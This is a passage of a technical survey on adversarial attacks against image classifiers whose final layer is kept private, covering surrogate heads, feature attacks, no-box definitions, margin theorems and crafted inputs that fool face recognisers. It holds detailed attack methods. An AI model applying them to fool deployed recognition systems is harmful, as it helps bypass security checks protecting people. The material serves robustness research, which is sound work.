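# Adversarial attacks on models whose output head is hidden: surrogate heads, feature attacks and unlabeled data

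## What is hidden and what the attacker still has

An adversarial attack is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, meant to make the model err. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and in most experiments the attacker can either inspect the whole model or send it images and see its outputs. A smaller literature covers attackers who cannot query the model or see its last part, which the owner keeps private. This situation is common because many organisations take a large network that someone else has published and train only a small final part on their own data.

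### Encoder and head

A deep neural network is a chain of functions. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, write it as F(x) = fₙ(θₙ, fₙ₋₁(θₙ₋₁, … f₁(θ₁, x))), where x is the input, each fᵢ is a layer and each θᵢ holds that layer's learned weights. Anyone can cut such a chain at a point of their choosing. The layers before the cut form the encoder f, which turns an image into a list of numbers, its features. The layers after the cut form the head h, which turns the features into an answer. The whole model is then

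y = h(f(x)).

In the simplest case, the head is a single linear layer that computes one weighted sum of the features per class and predicts the class with the largest sum. With 768 features and ten classes, it has 7,690 parameters, while a large encoder has many millions. The part the owner keeps secret can therefore be a very small share of the model.

Output heads often stay hidden for ordinary reasons. For example, a clinic might download a public image encoder, freeze its weights and train a head on its own labeled scans. An attacker can download the same encoder, but the head and the labels never leave the clinic.

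A manufacturer may instead split a model for engineering reasons. The early layers run on a camera or phone, which sends features to a server that runs the remaining layers. Someone who takes the device apart can read the layers stored on it but not those on the server.

Vertical federated learning, a form of joint training, produces another kind of hidden head. For example, a bank and a retailer might hold different facts about the same customers. Each trains an encoder on its own facts, and the bank, which knows who repaid their loans, also trains the head that combines the two sets of features. If the retailer is the attacker, it knows its own encoder completely and controls part of every input, but it can't see the labels or the head.

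### Budgets and gradients

An adversarial example is an input x′ that is close to an ordinary input x but that the model gets wrong. In an untargeted attack, the attacker's goal is any wrong answer, while in a targeted attack it is a particular wrong answer. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, use the standard definition of "close", which is that no pixel value changes by more than a budget ε. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 1/255 is a convenient unit for ε. With a budget of 8/255, a value of 100 can change to anything from 92 to 108.

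To find a harmful change within the budget, attackers borrow the machinery of training. A loss function L gives a large number when the model's answer is far from the correct label y. Training adjusts the weights to lower L. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The gradient of L with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL, gives the direction for every pixel at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

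x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(h(f(x)), y)).

FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" explains why this works so well using a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum w·x over n pixels. If the weights have average size m, adding ε · sign(w) to the image raises the score by ε·m·n. The effect grows with the number of pixels while the budget per pixel stays fixed, so many invisible changes add up to a large change in the output. In the paper's test on handwritten digits, a logistic regression trained to tell 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of FGSM images. The budget was 0.25, about 64/255, which is tolerable for digits that are almost pure black and white but far too large for photographs.

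For logistic regression the single step is exactly the worst change the budget permits. In a deep network the gradient describes the loss only near the starting image, and one long step can overshoot. *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a 2026 study of how researchers evaluate such attacks, accordingly notes that later work found FGSM to underestimate worst-case vulnerability. The remedy is to take many short steps and look again after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard attack under the name projected gradient descent (PGD):

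xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(h(f(xᵗ)), y))).

The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient there and moves every pixel by a small step α. The projection Π then brings any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back within that limit, and the loop repeats. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired class and steps to lower the loss.

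Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

All of this presumes that the attacker can compute ∇ₓL, and a hidden head prevents exactly that. By the chain rule the gradient is a product of two factors,

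∇ₓL = J(x)ᵀ · g,

where J(x) records how each feature responds to each pixel and g records how the loss responds to each feature. J depends on the encoder alone. The vector g depends on the head and the label. An attacker with a public encoder therefore lacks one vector, with as many entries as there are features, and has everything else. They can train a head of their own and use its g, which is the idea of a surrogate head. Or they can give up on the loss and simply push the features somewhere they do not belong, which is a feature attack. An attacker without the encoder lacks J as well. They must attack some other model, a substitute, and hope for transfer, meaning that an example made on one model also fools another.

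Mądry and colleagues' result does not carry over to these attackers. PGD on a surrogate finds a near-worst-case image for the surrogate, but the victim may not share that weakness. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which iterative attacks caused more errors than single-step attacks on the model that supplied the gradients, but transferred less often to other models.

### Three levels of access

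In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all of the victim's weights and can run PGD on it directly. A query-based black-box attacker sees no weights but can submit inputs and read outputs. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimates the gradient from those outputs. It nudges one pixel value up and then down, and uses the difference in the victim's confidence scores to estimate that value's entry in the gradient. An image for the classifier Inception-v3 has 268,203 values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 evaluations of the victim. To reduce the number of evaluations, *ZOO* updates only a few pixel values at a time.

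Papernot and colleagues needed only the label from each of the victim's outputs. They trained a substitute on these labels and attacked the substitute. Later work reduced the number of queries. SemiAdv, by Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), uses unlabeled images but still needs the victim to label some of them, once each.

No-box attackers make no queries to the victim model and have no access to its parameters, training set or outputs. Their adversarial examples must work on the first attempt.

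The hidden-head attacker does not fit neatly on this scale. With a public encoder, they have white-box access to nearly all of the model's weights but none to the head. This access makes them much stronger than a no-box attacker, but neither can check whether an attack works before using it.

### What "no-box" means

Attackers used this approach before it had its current name. Papernot and colleagues describe earlier attackers who collected their own labeled images and trained a substitute without querying the victim model. Papernot and colleagues set that approach aside because it needed too much data. Tramèr and colleagues tested their defence against what they called non-interactive black-box adversaries, who also send no queries.

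The term "no-box" seems to come from Chen and colleagues, who use it for a setting where the attacker has benign images and their class labels but knows nothing about the victim and may not query it. They don't pursue this setting because their method depends on queries. Sun and colleagues (2022) credit them with introducing it.

Li, Guo and Chen (2020) studied the idea as a problem in its own right in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*. Their attacker can gather only tens of images or fewer from the victim's problem domain, and trains each substitute model on at most 20. The attacker has no access to large training sets or to models pretrained on them.

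In the same year, Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, derived "no-box" from "Non-interactive blackBox" and allowed the attacker more. Their attacker knows a family of models that includes the victim, has a reference dataset similar to the victim's training data, and can train a representative member of the family. In one set of their experiments, the attacker doesn't know the architecture but has the victim's training data. They call this a no-box attack too, although it falls outside Li and colleagues' definition.

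Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks*, return to a stricter setting, in which the attacker has only some samples that the victim very probably classifies correctly. They argue that the number of samples must be limited because an attacker with as many images as the victim's owner could train a near copy, which would make the ban on using the training set pointless. Their main experiments use 1,000 images, an average of one per category, which is fifty times as many as Li and colleagues allow for one substitute.

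Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) define the strictest version of the no-box setting in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*. They require an attack to be "model-free", with no substitute model and no queries, and "data-free", with no dependence on the distribution of the training data. The attacker has only the image to be changed. By this standard, Li and colleagues had attempted a no-box attack only "in a loose sense".

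These definitions can classify the same attack differently. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 photographs of the right kind but doesn't know what kind of network the victim is. Sun and colleagues would count the attack as no-box. Li and colleagues would not, because the attacker has too many photographs. Bose and colleagues would not, because they require the attacker to know the kind of network, and Zhang and colleagues would not, because the attacker has such photographs at all. Two papers can therefore both report the best no-box attack so far after testing under quite different conditions.

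Only Bose and colleagues' definition covers the hidden-head attacker. It lets the known family of models be as narrow as the attacker's knowledge allows. One family they discuss is all linear classifiers on a fixed set of features, which amounts to a known encoder with an unknown linear head. The other definitions exclude any attacker who has part of the victim model.

### Access and data together

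We learn so little from the label that it is more useful to ask separately which part of the victim model the attacker has and what data they have. Each filled cell in the table contains one method, placed according to what its computation requires. "None" means no images other than the one being attacked.

| Part of the victim held | Labeled, similar data | Unlabeled, similar data | Unrelated data | None |
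|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | PGD through a surrogate head | Universal perturbation that shifts features | – | Feature attack away from the image's own features |
| Some layers | Feature attack towards a guide image | – | – | Dispersion reduction |
| Nothing | Prototypical reconstruction (Li and colleagues) | Reconstruction from rotated images (Li and colleagues) | Beyond ImageNet Attack | Hybrid Image Transformation (Zhang and colleagues) |

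A universal perturbation is one fixed change that the attacker adds to every input. An attacker with an encoder can compute it from unlabeled images. A guide image is an image of a different class whose features the attacker tries to imitate, so the guide-image attack needs labels. Dispersion reduction flattens the output of an early layer until it carries little information. The original versions of dispersion reduction and the guide-image attack used the layers of a substitute model, but the computation is the same with the victim's layers.

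In the bottom row, the attacker has to build or borrow everything. Li and colleagues train small networks to redraw images. In prototypical reconstruction, the network learns to turn every picture of a class into one chosen picture of that class, so training requires labels. In the rotation version, it learns to turn rotated pictures upright, which works with any picture. Beyond ImageNet Attack trains a network on one image domain to generate perturbations against models from unknown domains. Hybrid Image Transformation requires no training. It blurs the image and overlays the fine detail of a drawn geometric pattern.

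An attacker whose cell is empty may still be able to attack. Anyone who holds more of the victim can ignore part of it and use a method from a lower row, and anyone with data can ignore the data and use a method from the last column. Some data also falls between columns. Sun and colleagues also tried a surrogate trained on STL-10, a different image collection from the one used to train their victims. They describe such data as similar to the victim's but not from the same distribution, which puts it somewhere between the second and third columns.

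### Measuring success

Papers report an attack's outcome in two main ways. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test images that the victim still classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of images on which the attack works, usually counted only among those the victim classified correctly beforehand. The two are easy to confuse because a low value of one tends to go with a high value of the other.

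Sun and colleagues treat lower accuracy under attack as higher success, which is harmless when they rank several attacks on one victim model but misleading across victims with different clean accuracies. If a is the clean accuracy and b the accuracy under attack, and if the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, the success rate among initially correct images is 1 − b/a. Among their victims, clean accuracy is 51.28% for SENet and 74.21% for ResNet-152, so an attack that left both at 40% would have broken 22% of SENet's correct answers and 46% of ResNet-152's.

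A worse mistake is to read the error rate under attack as the attack's success rate. Bose and colleagues tested several attacks, with a budget of about 8/255, on a DenseNet-121 classifier hardened by Tramèr and colleagues' method. Under one older attack the classifier's error rate was 20.3%, but its error rate on clean images was already 21.5%, so the attack achieved nothing.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only images that all ten of their ordinarily trained victims classify correctly. For those victims, the success rate is 100% minus the accuracy under attack. The filter favors easier images, so the figures are not directly comparable with results on unfiltered images. It was not applied to the six defended models they also test. None of these measures covers targeted attacks, where a victim's accuracy can drop to zero without any image being classified as the attacker's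 chosen class.

Even a correct success rate doesn't show what caused the errors, because any large enough disturbance will make a classifier fail, and no-box experiments often allow large ones. Li and colleagues and Sun and colleagues use budgets of 0.1, or 25.5/255, in their main tests on photographs, as do Zhang and colleagues in their no-box comparison. That is more than three times the budget in Bose and colleagues' tests on colour images. A random-noise control measures how many errors meaningless noise causes under the same budget. Only errors beyond that number are evidence that the surrogate, the features or the collected images gave the attacker any information about the victim.

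Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument explains why the excess should be large when the attacker does know something. Zero-mean noise has an expected effect of zero on any fixed weighted sum, because its positive and negative contributions cancel on average. If all n weights have the same size m, random changes of ±ε typically move the score by ε·m·√n, while changes that follow the signs of the weights move it by ε·m·n. For an image of 268,203 values, the aligned change is about 518 times as strong. Their experiments also suggest that random noise almost never falls along the directions that matter. A digit classifier with a clean error of about 1% misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images at a budget of 0.25. After training on images with random ±ε noise, the error on FGSM images was still 86.2%, while a similar network trained on FGSM images had an error of 17.9%.

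A fair random-noise control moves every pixel by exactly ε, up or down at random, because FGSM also moves every pixel by the full ε. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has a typical size of only 0.58ε, so using it instead makes the attack look better.

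## Mathematical arguments for attacking a head that cannot be seen

An attacker with the victim's encoder can compute how far any perturbation moves an image's features, but can't check whether the victim's answer changes. For a linear head, a few lines of algebra relate the feature movement to the change in the answer.

### The margin condition

A linear head gives class c the score z_c = w_c·f(x) + b_c, where w_c is the weight vector of class c and b_c is a constant. Suppose the victim correctly assigns an image to class y. Its margin over another class j is m_j = z_y − z_j, a positive number. If the attacker changes the features by Δ, every score changes by w_c·Δ, so class j overtakes class y exactly when

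(w_j − w_y)·Δ > m_j.

An untargeted attack succeeds if any wrong class meets this condition. In a targeted attack, the chosen class must also overtake every other class.

The left side equals |w_j − w_y| · |Δ| · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Since cos θ is at most 1, the attack can succeed only if |Δ| is greater than m_j / |w_j − w_y|, which is the distance in feature space from the image to the boundary between the two classes. The attack can still fail when |Δ| is this large, because cos θ may be zero or negative.

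For example, a Δ that raises all class scores by the same amount leaves the order of the classes unchanged, however long Δ is, because every (w_j − w_y)·Δ is zero. Stretching the features doesn't help the attacker either. If the constants b_c are zero, adding t·f(x) to the features multiplies every score by 1 + t, which widens every margin when t is positive. An attacker who cared only about distance could therefore move the features a long way and leave the victim more confident in the correct answer.

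This gap matters for feature attacks because changing a model's features is easy but does not guarantee a changed answer. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, disrupt a public encoder's features as much as possible. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, state changed features and a changed answer as separate conditions, and call the changed answer the attacker's ultimate goal.

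The number of classes determines how much of the feature space is useless to the attacker. With ten classes, the nine difference vectors w_j − w_y for a given correct class y span at most nine dimensions, so 512 features leave at least 503 independent directions in which the features can move without changing the answer. With two classes, there are 511 such directions. With 1,000 classes, the difference vectors can span the whole space, and then every direction changes at least one margin.

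### Well-aimed and random changes

The effect of a feature change Δ depends heavily on its direction. Suppose there are 512 features, Δ has length |Δ| = 10, and each weight difference has length |w_j − w_y| = 1. If Δ points exactly along w_j − w_y, the logit of class j rises by 10 relative to that of class y. If Δ points in a random direction, the gain averages zero and its typical size is 10/√512, or about 0.44, so the aligned change is about 23 times as strong.

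That figure is for a single wrong class. With more wrong classes, it is more likely that at least one gains by luck. To keep the illustration simple, the table treats the gains of different classes as independent.

| Number of classes | Average gain of the best wrong class | Chance of a wrong answer if every margin is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.66 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | nearly 100% |

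The last row overstates the attacker's gain. Real margins are unequal, and for most images the great majority of the 999 wrong classes are far behind the correct one. The gains are also correlated, since every difference w_j − w_y contains the same w_y. If the weight vectors were equally long and roughly perpendicular, this shared term would lower the average best gain from 1.4 to about 1.0. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that ResNet-18, a common image classifier, reads 1,000 classes from 512 features, so its class vectors can't all be perpendicular.

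Even so, an untargeted attack that disturbs the features without knowing the head is clearly much more likely to succeed against a victim with 1,000 classes than against one that separates healthy scans from diseased ones. A high success rate on a many-class victim is thus weak evidence that the same attack will work on a two-class victim. Extra classes don't help a targeted attacker, because each one is another class the model could predict instead of the target.

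Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, derive the full distribution behind the 0.44. They consider two networks that compute the same function but whose features differ by a random rotation. They add the feature change that most harms the first network to the features of the second. The harm to the second network divided by the harm to the first has mean 0 and variance 1/H, where H is the number of features, and is as likely to be negative as positive. The calculation also applies to a hidden head, because trying a fixed change on randomly rotated features is equivalent to trying it on a randomly chosen head. By their tail bound, a random change in the example has a chance below 1 in 13,000 of gaining or losing more than 2 against a given class.

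Even a little knowledge of the head can help an attacker considerably, however. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied attacks on linear classifiers in which the attacker is restricted to a random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space but can choose the best direction within it. The smallest successful change is about √(d/m) times as long as it would be without the restriction. In the paper, d is the number of pixel values, but the theorem also applies to a linear head that takes features as its input. Suppose an attacker learned the head's weights along five random directions in a 512-dimensional feature space. The best combination of those five would gain about 10·√(5/512), or 1.0, which is more than twice the typical result of a random change. The theorem's constants are loose when m is this small, so 1.0 is a typical value and not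 a guarantee.

### Robustness theorems for linear heads

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves two theorems about the robustness a linear head inherits from its encoder. The paper is written for defenders, but attackers can use the same results to determine when an attack cannot succeed.

One theorem shows that the margin condition is necessary for an attack to succeed. If no perturbation within the budget can move an image's features by more than the smallest value of m_j / |w_j − w_y| over all wrong classes, then none can change the model's answer. If the features can move further, the theorem doesn't determine whether an attack can succeed.

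The other theorem concerns the average loss. Let S be the average, over a set of images, of the largest feature shift that the budget permits. For the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, and a fixed set of images,

loss under attack − clean loss ≤ 2 · max_c |w_c| · S.

Nern and colleagues extend this to unseen images by assuming that the loss is bounded and that the images are drawn independently of the model, and by adding a term that shrinks as the number of images grows. Estimating S requires no labels and no head, so anyone with a public encoder and suitable images can do it. If S is small, the average loss cannot rise much unless the head has large weights, but an attack can still fail when S is large.

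The inequality held in all their tests, and the measured rise in loss, divided by the weight term, was only about 1/55 to 1/12 of S. They tested the margin theorem on the same victims, which were linear heads on two frozen encoders. The encoders' makers had trained both on adversarial examples to make them robust, one on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and the other on ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The attack in the table is PGD with full access to the head.

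| Encoder's training data | Victim's task | ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Images meeting the theorem's condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 8/255 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing, 10 classes) | 8/255 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image (scenes, 6 classes) | 8/255 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
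| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 1/255 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 1/255 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Every image that met the condition kept its answer, as the theorem requires. The last two columns are more useful to an attacker. In the first row, 42.2% of images withstood PGD but only 13.4% met the condition. For the 28.8% that withstood PGD without meeting the condition, the features could move further than the theorem's limit, but an attack through the true head still failed, so a large Δ does not always mean a wrong answer. The 28.8% figure is slightly uncertain because Nern and colleagues also used PGD to find the largest feature shift, and the search may have missed larger shifts.

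The ImageNet rows also show that robustness depends on both the encoder and the images. The hardened ImageNet encoder had an S of 1.27 on ImageNet and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, whose small grey images had to be enlarged to fit. An attacker who knows only that a victim uses a hardened encoder should therefore measure S on images like the victim's before ruling out an attack.

### Why a poor surrogate head can still work

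So far Δ has been any change to the features. Attackers who can change only pixels do not choose Δ freely. For a small pixel change δ, the features change by about Jδ, where J is the encoder's factor in the chain rule, its Jacobian. Write v for the head's direction w_j − w_y. The gain of class j is then

v·(Jδ) = (Jᵀv)·δ,

so the input gradient is Jᵀv, and for a given length of δ that is also the best direction to move the pixels.

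Stevinson and colleagues proved this for networks in which the encoder is also linear, and checked it on small synthetic classifiers that were over 95% accurate. They limited δ to a total length of 0.2, with inputs between 0 and 1. PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the formula's prediction, compared with 0.00 for random directions.

An attacker with a surrogate head uses its direction u in place of v and moves the pixels along Jᵀu. The two heads may disagree badly about the features and still agree about the pixels, because

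cos(Jᵀu, Jᵀv) = uᵀ(JJᵀ)v / (|Jᵀu| · |Jᵀv|).

If JJᵀ is far from a multiple of the identity matrix, this can be very different from the cosine between u and v.

The smallest example, again with invented numbers, has two features and JJᵀ = diag(100, 1), so the first feature is ten times as sensitive to the pixels as the second. Let the true head's direction be v = (1, 1)/√2 and the surrogate's be u = (1, −1)/√2. These directions are perpendicular, so the surrogate is no better than a random guess at the head. But uᵀ(JJᵀ)v = (100 − 1)/2 = 49.5, and both input gradients have a squared length of (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5, so their cosine is 49.5/50.5, or 0.98. The first feature dominates both gradients, and the heads' opposite signs on the second feature barely change them.

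FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the gradient. In this example, the two heads' gradients differ in sign at a pixel only if the second feature's normalised response to that pixel is more than ten times the first's.

The sign of the whole gradient does matter, however. If the surrogate's direction is (−1, 1)/√2 instead, the cosine is −0.98, so the attacker pushes in almost exactly the wrong direction and, against a two-class victim, makes the correct answer more secure. A surrogate head can therefore be poor in most respects, but it has to get the sign right along the encoder's most sensitive directions. Even a few labeled images may help by showing which class has the higher value of a dominant feature.

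A feature attack shows the same difficulty more clearly. In the example, the pixel change δ that moves the features furthest changes only the first feature. With the right sign, it achieves 99.5% of the best possible gain for v. But δ and −δ move the features equally far, to a first approximation, so maximising the distance does not determine which sign to use. If the hidden head depends only on the second feature, so that v = (0, 1), the same attack gains nothing.

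With more features, the effect depends on how unequal the eigenvalues of JJᵀ are. If all 512 are equal, the cosine between the input gradients of two random heads has a typical magnitude of 0.044, matching the earlier result for random directions. If five eigenvalues are 100 and the other 507 are 1, the typical magnitude rises to about 0.22, as if there were only 20 features. For random heads, the cosine is still equally likely to be positive or negative. Unequal eigenvalues therefore increase the attacker's potential gain, but the attacker needs some knowledge of the task to achieve it reliably.

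Older theory supports using this cosine to measure transfer. *TRS* (2021) uses the similarity of two models' loss gradients and the models' smoothness, meaning how slowly their gradients change, to derive upper and lower bounds on the probability of transfer. The bounds are closer together for smoother models. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) uses a version of the lower bound to study substitute models that have had some adversarial training. When the head is hidden, both models contain the same J, so by the Jacobian argument their gradients might be similar even when their heads are not.

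Only experiments can show whether real encoders have sufficiently uneven Jacobians. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) links transfer to shared encoders and pretraining, and suggests that a shared encoder may make two detectors sensitive to similar changes in the input. That fits the argument, but the study did not measure gradients, so it can't rule out other explanations.

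### The split-learning argument

In *On the Robustness of Split Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) try to prove the stronger claim that a feature attack will raise the victim's loss. In their setting, clients keep the first and last layers of a model and a server holds the middle layers. The attacker is the server, which trains shadow layers to imitate the clients' first layers. Its attack, SLADV, perturbs an image so that the features after the middle layers point in a different direction.

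The first half of the proof concerns the shadow layers, whose gradients would match those of the real layers if both produced the same output for every input. For the realistic case in which the outputs differ by at most d, Fan and colleagues argue that the gradients differ by at most about 2d/|δ|. This bound is useful only when d is much smaller than |δ|, but |δ| must itself be small because the rest of the proof treats the model as linear around the image. Similar outputs alone don't guarantee similar gradients. For example, adding 0.01·sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. An attacker who has the victim's actual encoder doesn't need this half of the proof, because they have nothing to imitate.

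The second half of the proof concerns the hidden output layers and would apply to any feature attack. Let o be the clean features and g the gradient of the loss with respect to them. A feature change Δ raises the loss, to a first approximation, if g·Δ is positive. The proof shows in three steps that g·Δ is positive.

1. The output layers are nearly linear, and features of zero give outputs of zero and a huge loss. Since the loss at o is small, g·o must be negative.
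2. The attack lowers the similarity between the clean and the perturbed features, so o·Δ is negative. This step also assumes that the real and the shadow features are close.
3. Therefore g·Δ is positive.

Step 1 holds for a linear head without bias terms, under weaker assumptions than the proof makes. With cross-entropy, g·o equals the probability-weighted average of the class scores minus the score of the correct class, which is negative whenever the correct class has the highest score. The loss at zero features is only the natural logarithm of the number of classes, or about 2.3 for ten classes.

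Step 3 does not follow, because two vectors can both point away from o and from each other. For example, if o = (1, 0), g = (−1, 3) and Δ = (−1, −3), then g·o = −1 and o·Δ = −1, as the first two steps require. But g·Δ = 1 − 9 = −8, so the attack would lower the loss.

The step holds if Δ points exactly opposite to o. But such a change only shrinks the features, and a linear head without constants keeps its ranking of the classes until the features pass through zero, so the loss would rise while the answer stayed correct. SLADV's objective doesn't favor this change either, because cosine similarity ignores length. The analysis sets the length of the features to 1 both before and after the attack, which implies o·Δ = −|Δ|²/2. A change of length 0.1 is then almost perpendicular to o, with a cosine of −0.05. Knowing that o·Δ is negative therefore barely restricts the direction of Δ. Since the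 margin condition depends on that direction, the support for SLADV has to come from its experiments.

### Nonlinear heads

Nern and colleagues state that their theorems do not cover nonlinear heads, such as a small network of two or three layers. For a smooth head, part of the margin condition still holds if v is replaced by the gradient of z_j − z_y, averaged along the straight line from the old features to the new ones. The gain of class j over class y is the dot product of Δ with this average. If the gradient is never longer than K, a successful Δ must be longer than m_j / K. This is the same necessary condition with K in place of |w_j − w_y|, though K may be so large that the limit is of little use.

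Directions that are harmless with a linear head may not be harmless with a nonlinear one, which can change its answer when the features are only scaled up, or when they move further in a direction that had no effect at first. This may help an attacker who perturbs the features at random, but it works against one who uses a linear surrogate, because the surrogate's single direction u is at best correct near the original image.

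Fawzi and colleagues extend their √(d/m) result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries are nearly flat, and report that it closely predicts how the image classifiers they tested behave on pixel inputs. Their proof requires a very flat boundary. For a single random direction among 512 features, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 2,560 times the distance to the boundary. A linear head always meets this condition because its boundary between any two classes is flat. A nonlinear head might behave in roughly the same way without meeting the condition, but the theorem would not explain why.

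*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) drives an image's features towards those of a fixed "threat image" without knowing the victim's task. If the two sets of features became equal, any head, linear or not, would give both images the same answer. An approximate match can also be enough. The margin theorem of Nern and colleagues, applied to the threat image, guarantees that a linear head gives both images the same class if the distance between their features is less than the threat image's smallest m_j / |w_j − w_y|. The attacker can measure the distance but not the margin, doesn't know which class the victim assigns to the threat image, and may not get close enough within the pixel budget. However, the attacker doesn't need to know the head's direction and can work on most of the remaining problem without access to the head.

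### Fine-tuned encoders

Many owners also fine-tune the encoder, which means that they continue to train its weights on their own data. The attacker then holds an outdated copy. If the victim's Jacobian is J + E, a perturbation δ computed with J gives class j a gain of about

v·Jδ + v·Eδ,

where v now belongs to the head that the owner trained along with the new encoder. The attack still works if the sum exceeds the margin. Nothing in the algebra prevents E from cancelling the attacker's gain.

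The theorems on linear heads remain true after fine-tuning, but they apply to the new features, which the attacker can't compute. Nern and colleagues found that S before fine-tuning did not predict robustness afterwards. With the CIFAR-100 encoder and a budget of 8/255, fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 70.9% to 94.2% but lowered accuracy under PGD from 42.2% to 3.9%, while S rose from 0.98 to 8.93. With the ImageNet encoder and a budget of 1/255, fine-tuning on Fashion-MNIST raised clean accuracy from 87.2% to 95.7% and accuracy under PGD from 0% to 63.5%, while S fell from 53.2 to 9.0. PGD had full access to the fine-tuned models in these tests, so the results don't show whether perturbations made with the old encoder would have fooled them.

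Lei and colleagues cite earlier attacks on public encoders that still worked after the encoders were fine-tuned. Gupta and colleagues' experiments on language models suggest a possible reason. They compared 13 versions of one model, fine-tuned on different data or for different lengths of time. For the same text, the inner representations of any two versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Attacks on the representations of one version often worked on the others. No version was fine-tuned for more than 800 steps, so the result may not apply to an encoder that its owner has heavily retrained.

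## Experiments with the victim's public encoder and no head

The damage an attacker can do with a real encoder depends on how unevenly the encoder responds to pixel changes and on where the decision boundaries of real heads lie. Researchers have measured this damage since 2018, first on face recognisers and small image classifiers and more recently on large encoders that serve many tasks. In most of these tests, the victim's owner leaves the encoder frozen, so the attacker has an exact copy of everything except the head.

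### Early attacks on transfer learning

Training a new head on someone else's encoder is called transfer learning. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) attacked models built this way. Their attacker knows that the victim copied the first k layers of a public model, and has one image of the class they want the victim to predict, called the guide image. The attacker changes the pixels of another image until its features at layer k resemble those of the guide image. The later layers, which the attacker can't see, should then classify both images the same way.

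To impersonate someone to a face recogniser, this attacker needs a photograph of that person. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, object that someone with such a photograph could simply show it to the system. Their attack needs no image from any of the victim's classes and exploits the fact that a linear head scores each class by a weighted sum of features. If feature i has the value t and all other features are zero, class c gets the score t·w_{c,i} + b_c. When t is large enough, the class with the largest weight on feature i wins, whatever that feature represents. With two classes whose weights on the feature differ by d, and ignoring the biases b_c, the model's confidence in the winner is 1/(1 + e^(−td)). At t = 1,000, a difference of 0.0046 gives 99% confidence.

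To craft an input for feature i, Rezaei and Liu start from a blank image and take 50,000 gradient steps to lower

L = (f_i(x) − 1000)² + 0.01 · Σ max(0, f_l(x))²,

where the sum runs over all the other features. They put no limit on the pixel changes, so the result is a synthetic picture and not an adversarial example in the usual sense. Their encoder was VGG-Face, which can recognise 2,622 people and outputs 4,096 features. They trained new heads on it for 5 to 20 people and counted how many crafted pictures the victim assigned to any of these people with more than 99% confidence.

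| People in the victim's task | Clean accuracy | Crafted pictures accepted | Average tries to trigger every person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.12% | 87.82% | 48 |
| 10 | 98.43% | 83.07% | 150 |
| 15 | 97.16% | 82.05% | 323 |
| 20 | 96.87% | 79.16% | 413 |

The last row comes from a single trained model, and the others are averages over 50. Being mistaken for any registered person may be enough to open a door, but impersonating a specific person requires a query-based attack, in which the attacker submits one picture after another and observes the answers.

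As a control, Rezaei and Liu showed the five-person victim ordinary photographs of strangers. It accepted 12.60% of them, so the attack accounts for most of the 87.82% acceptance rate. With an extra class for unknown faces, the victim rejected all the strangers but still accepted 78.24% of the crafted pictures. The attack also worked on nonlinear heads. A victim with three new layers instead of one accepted 85.67% of the crafted pictures. A speech recogniser pretrained on spoken digits and retrained on five commands accepted 98.21% of crafted sounds.

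The method's weakness is that it needs feature values larger than any real face produces. In ordinary photographs, the largest feature averaged 23.86 and never exceeded 47.22. When Rezaei and Liu lowered t from 1,000 to 200, the victim accepted only 0.27% of the pictures.

### Class centres and a borrowed head

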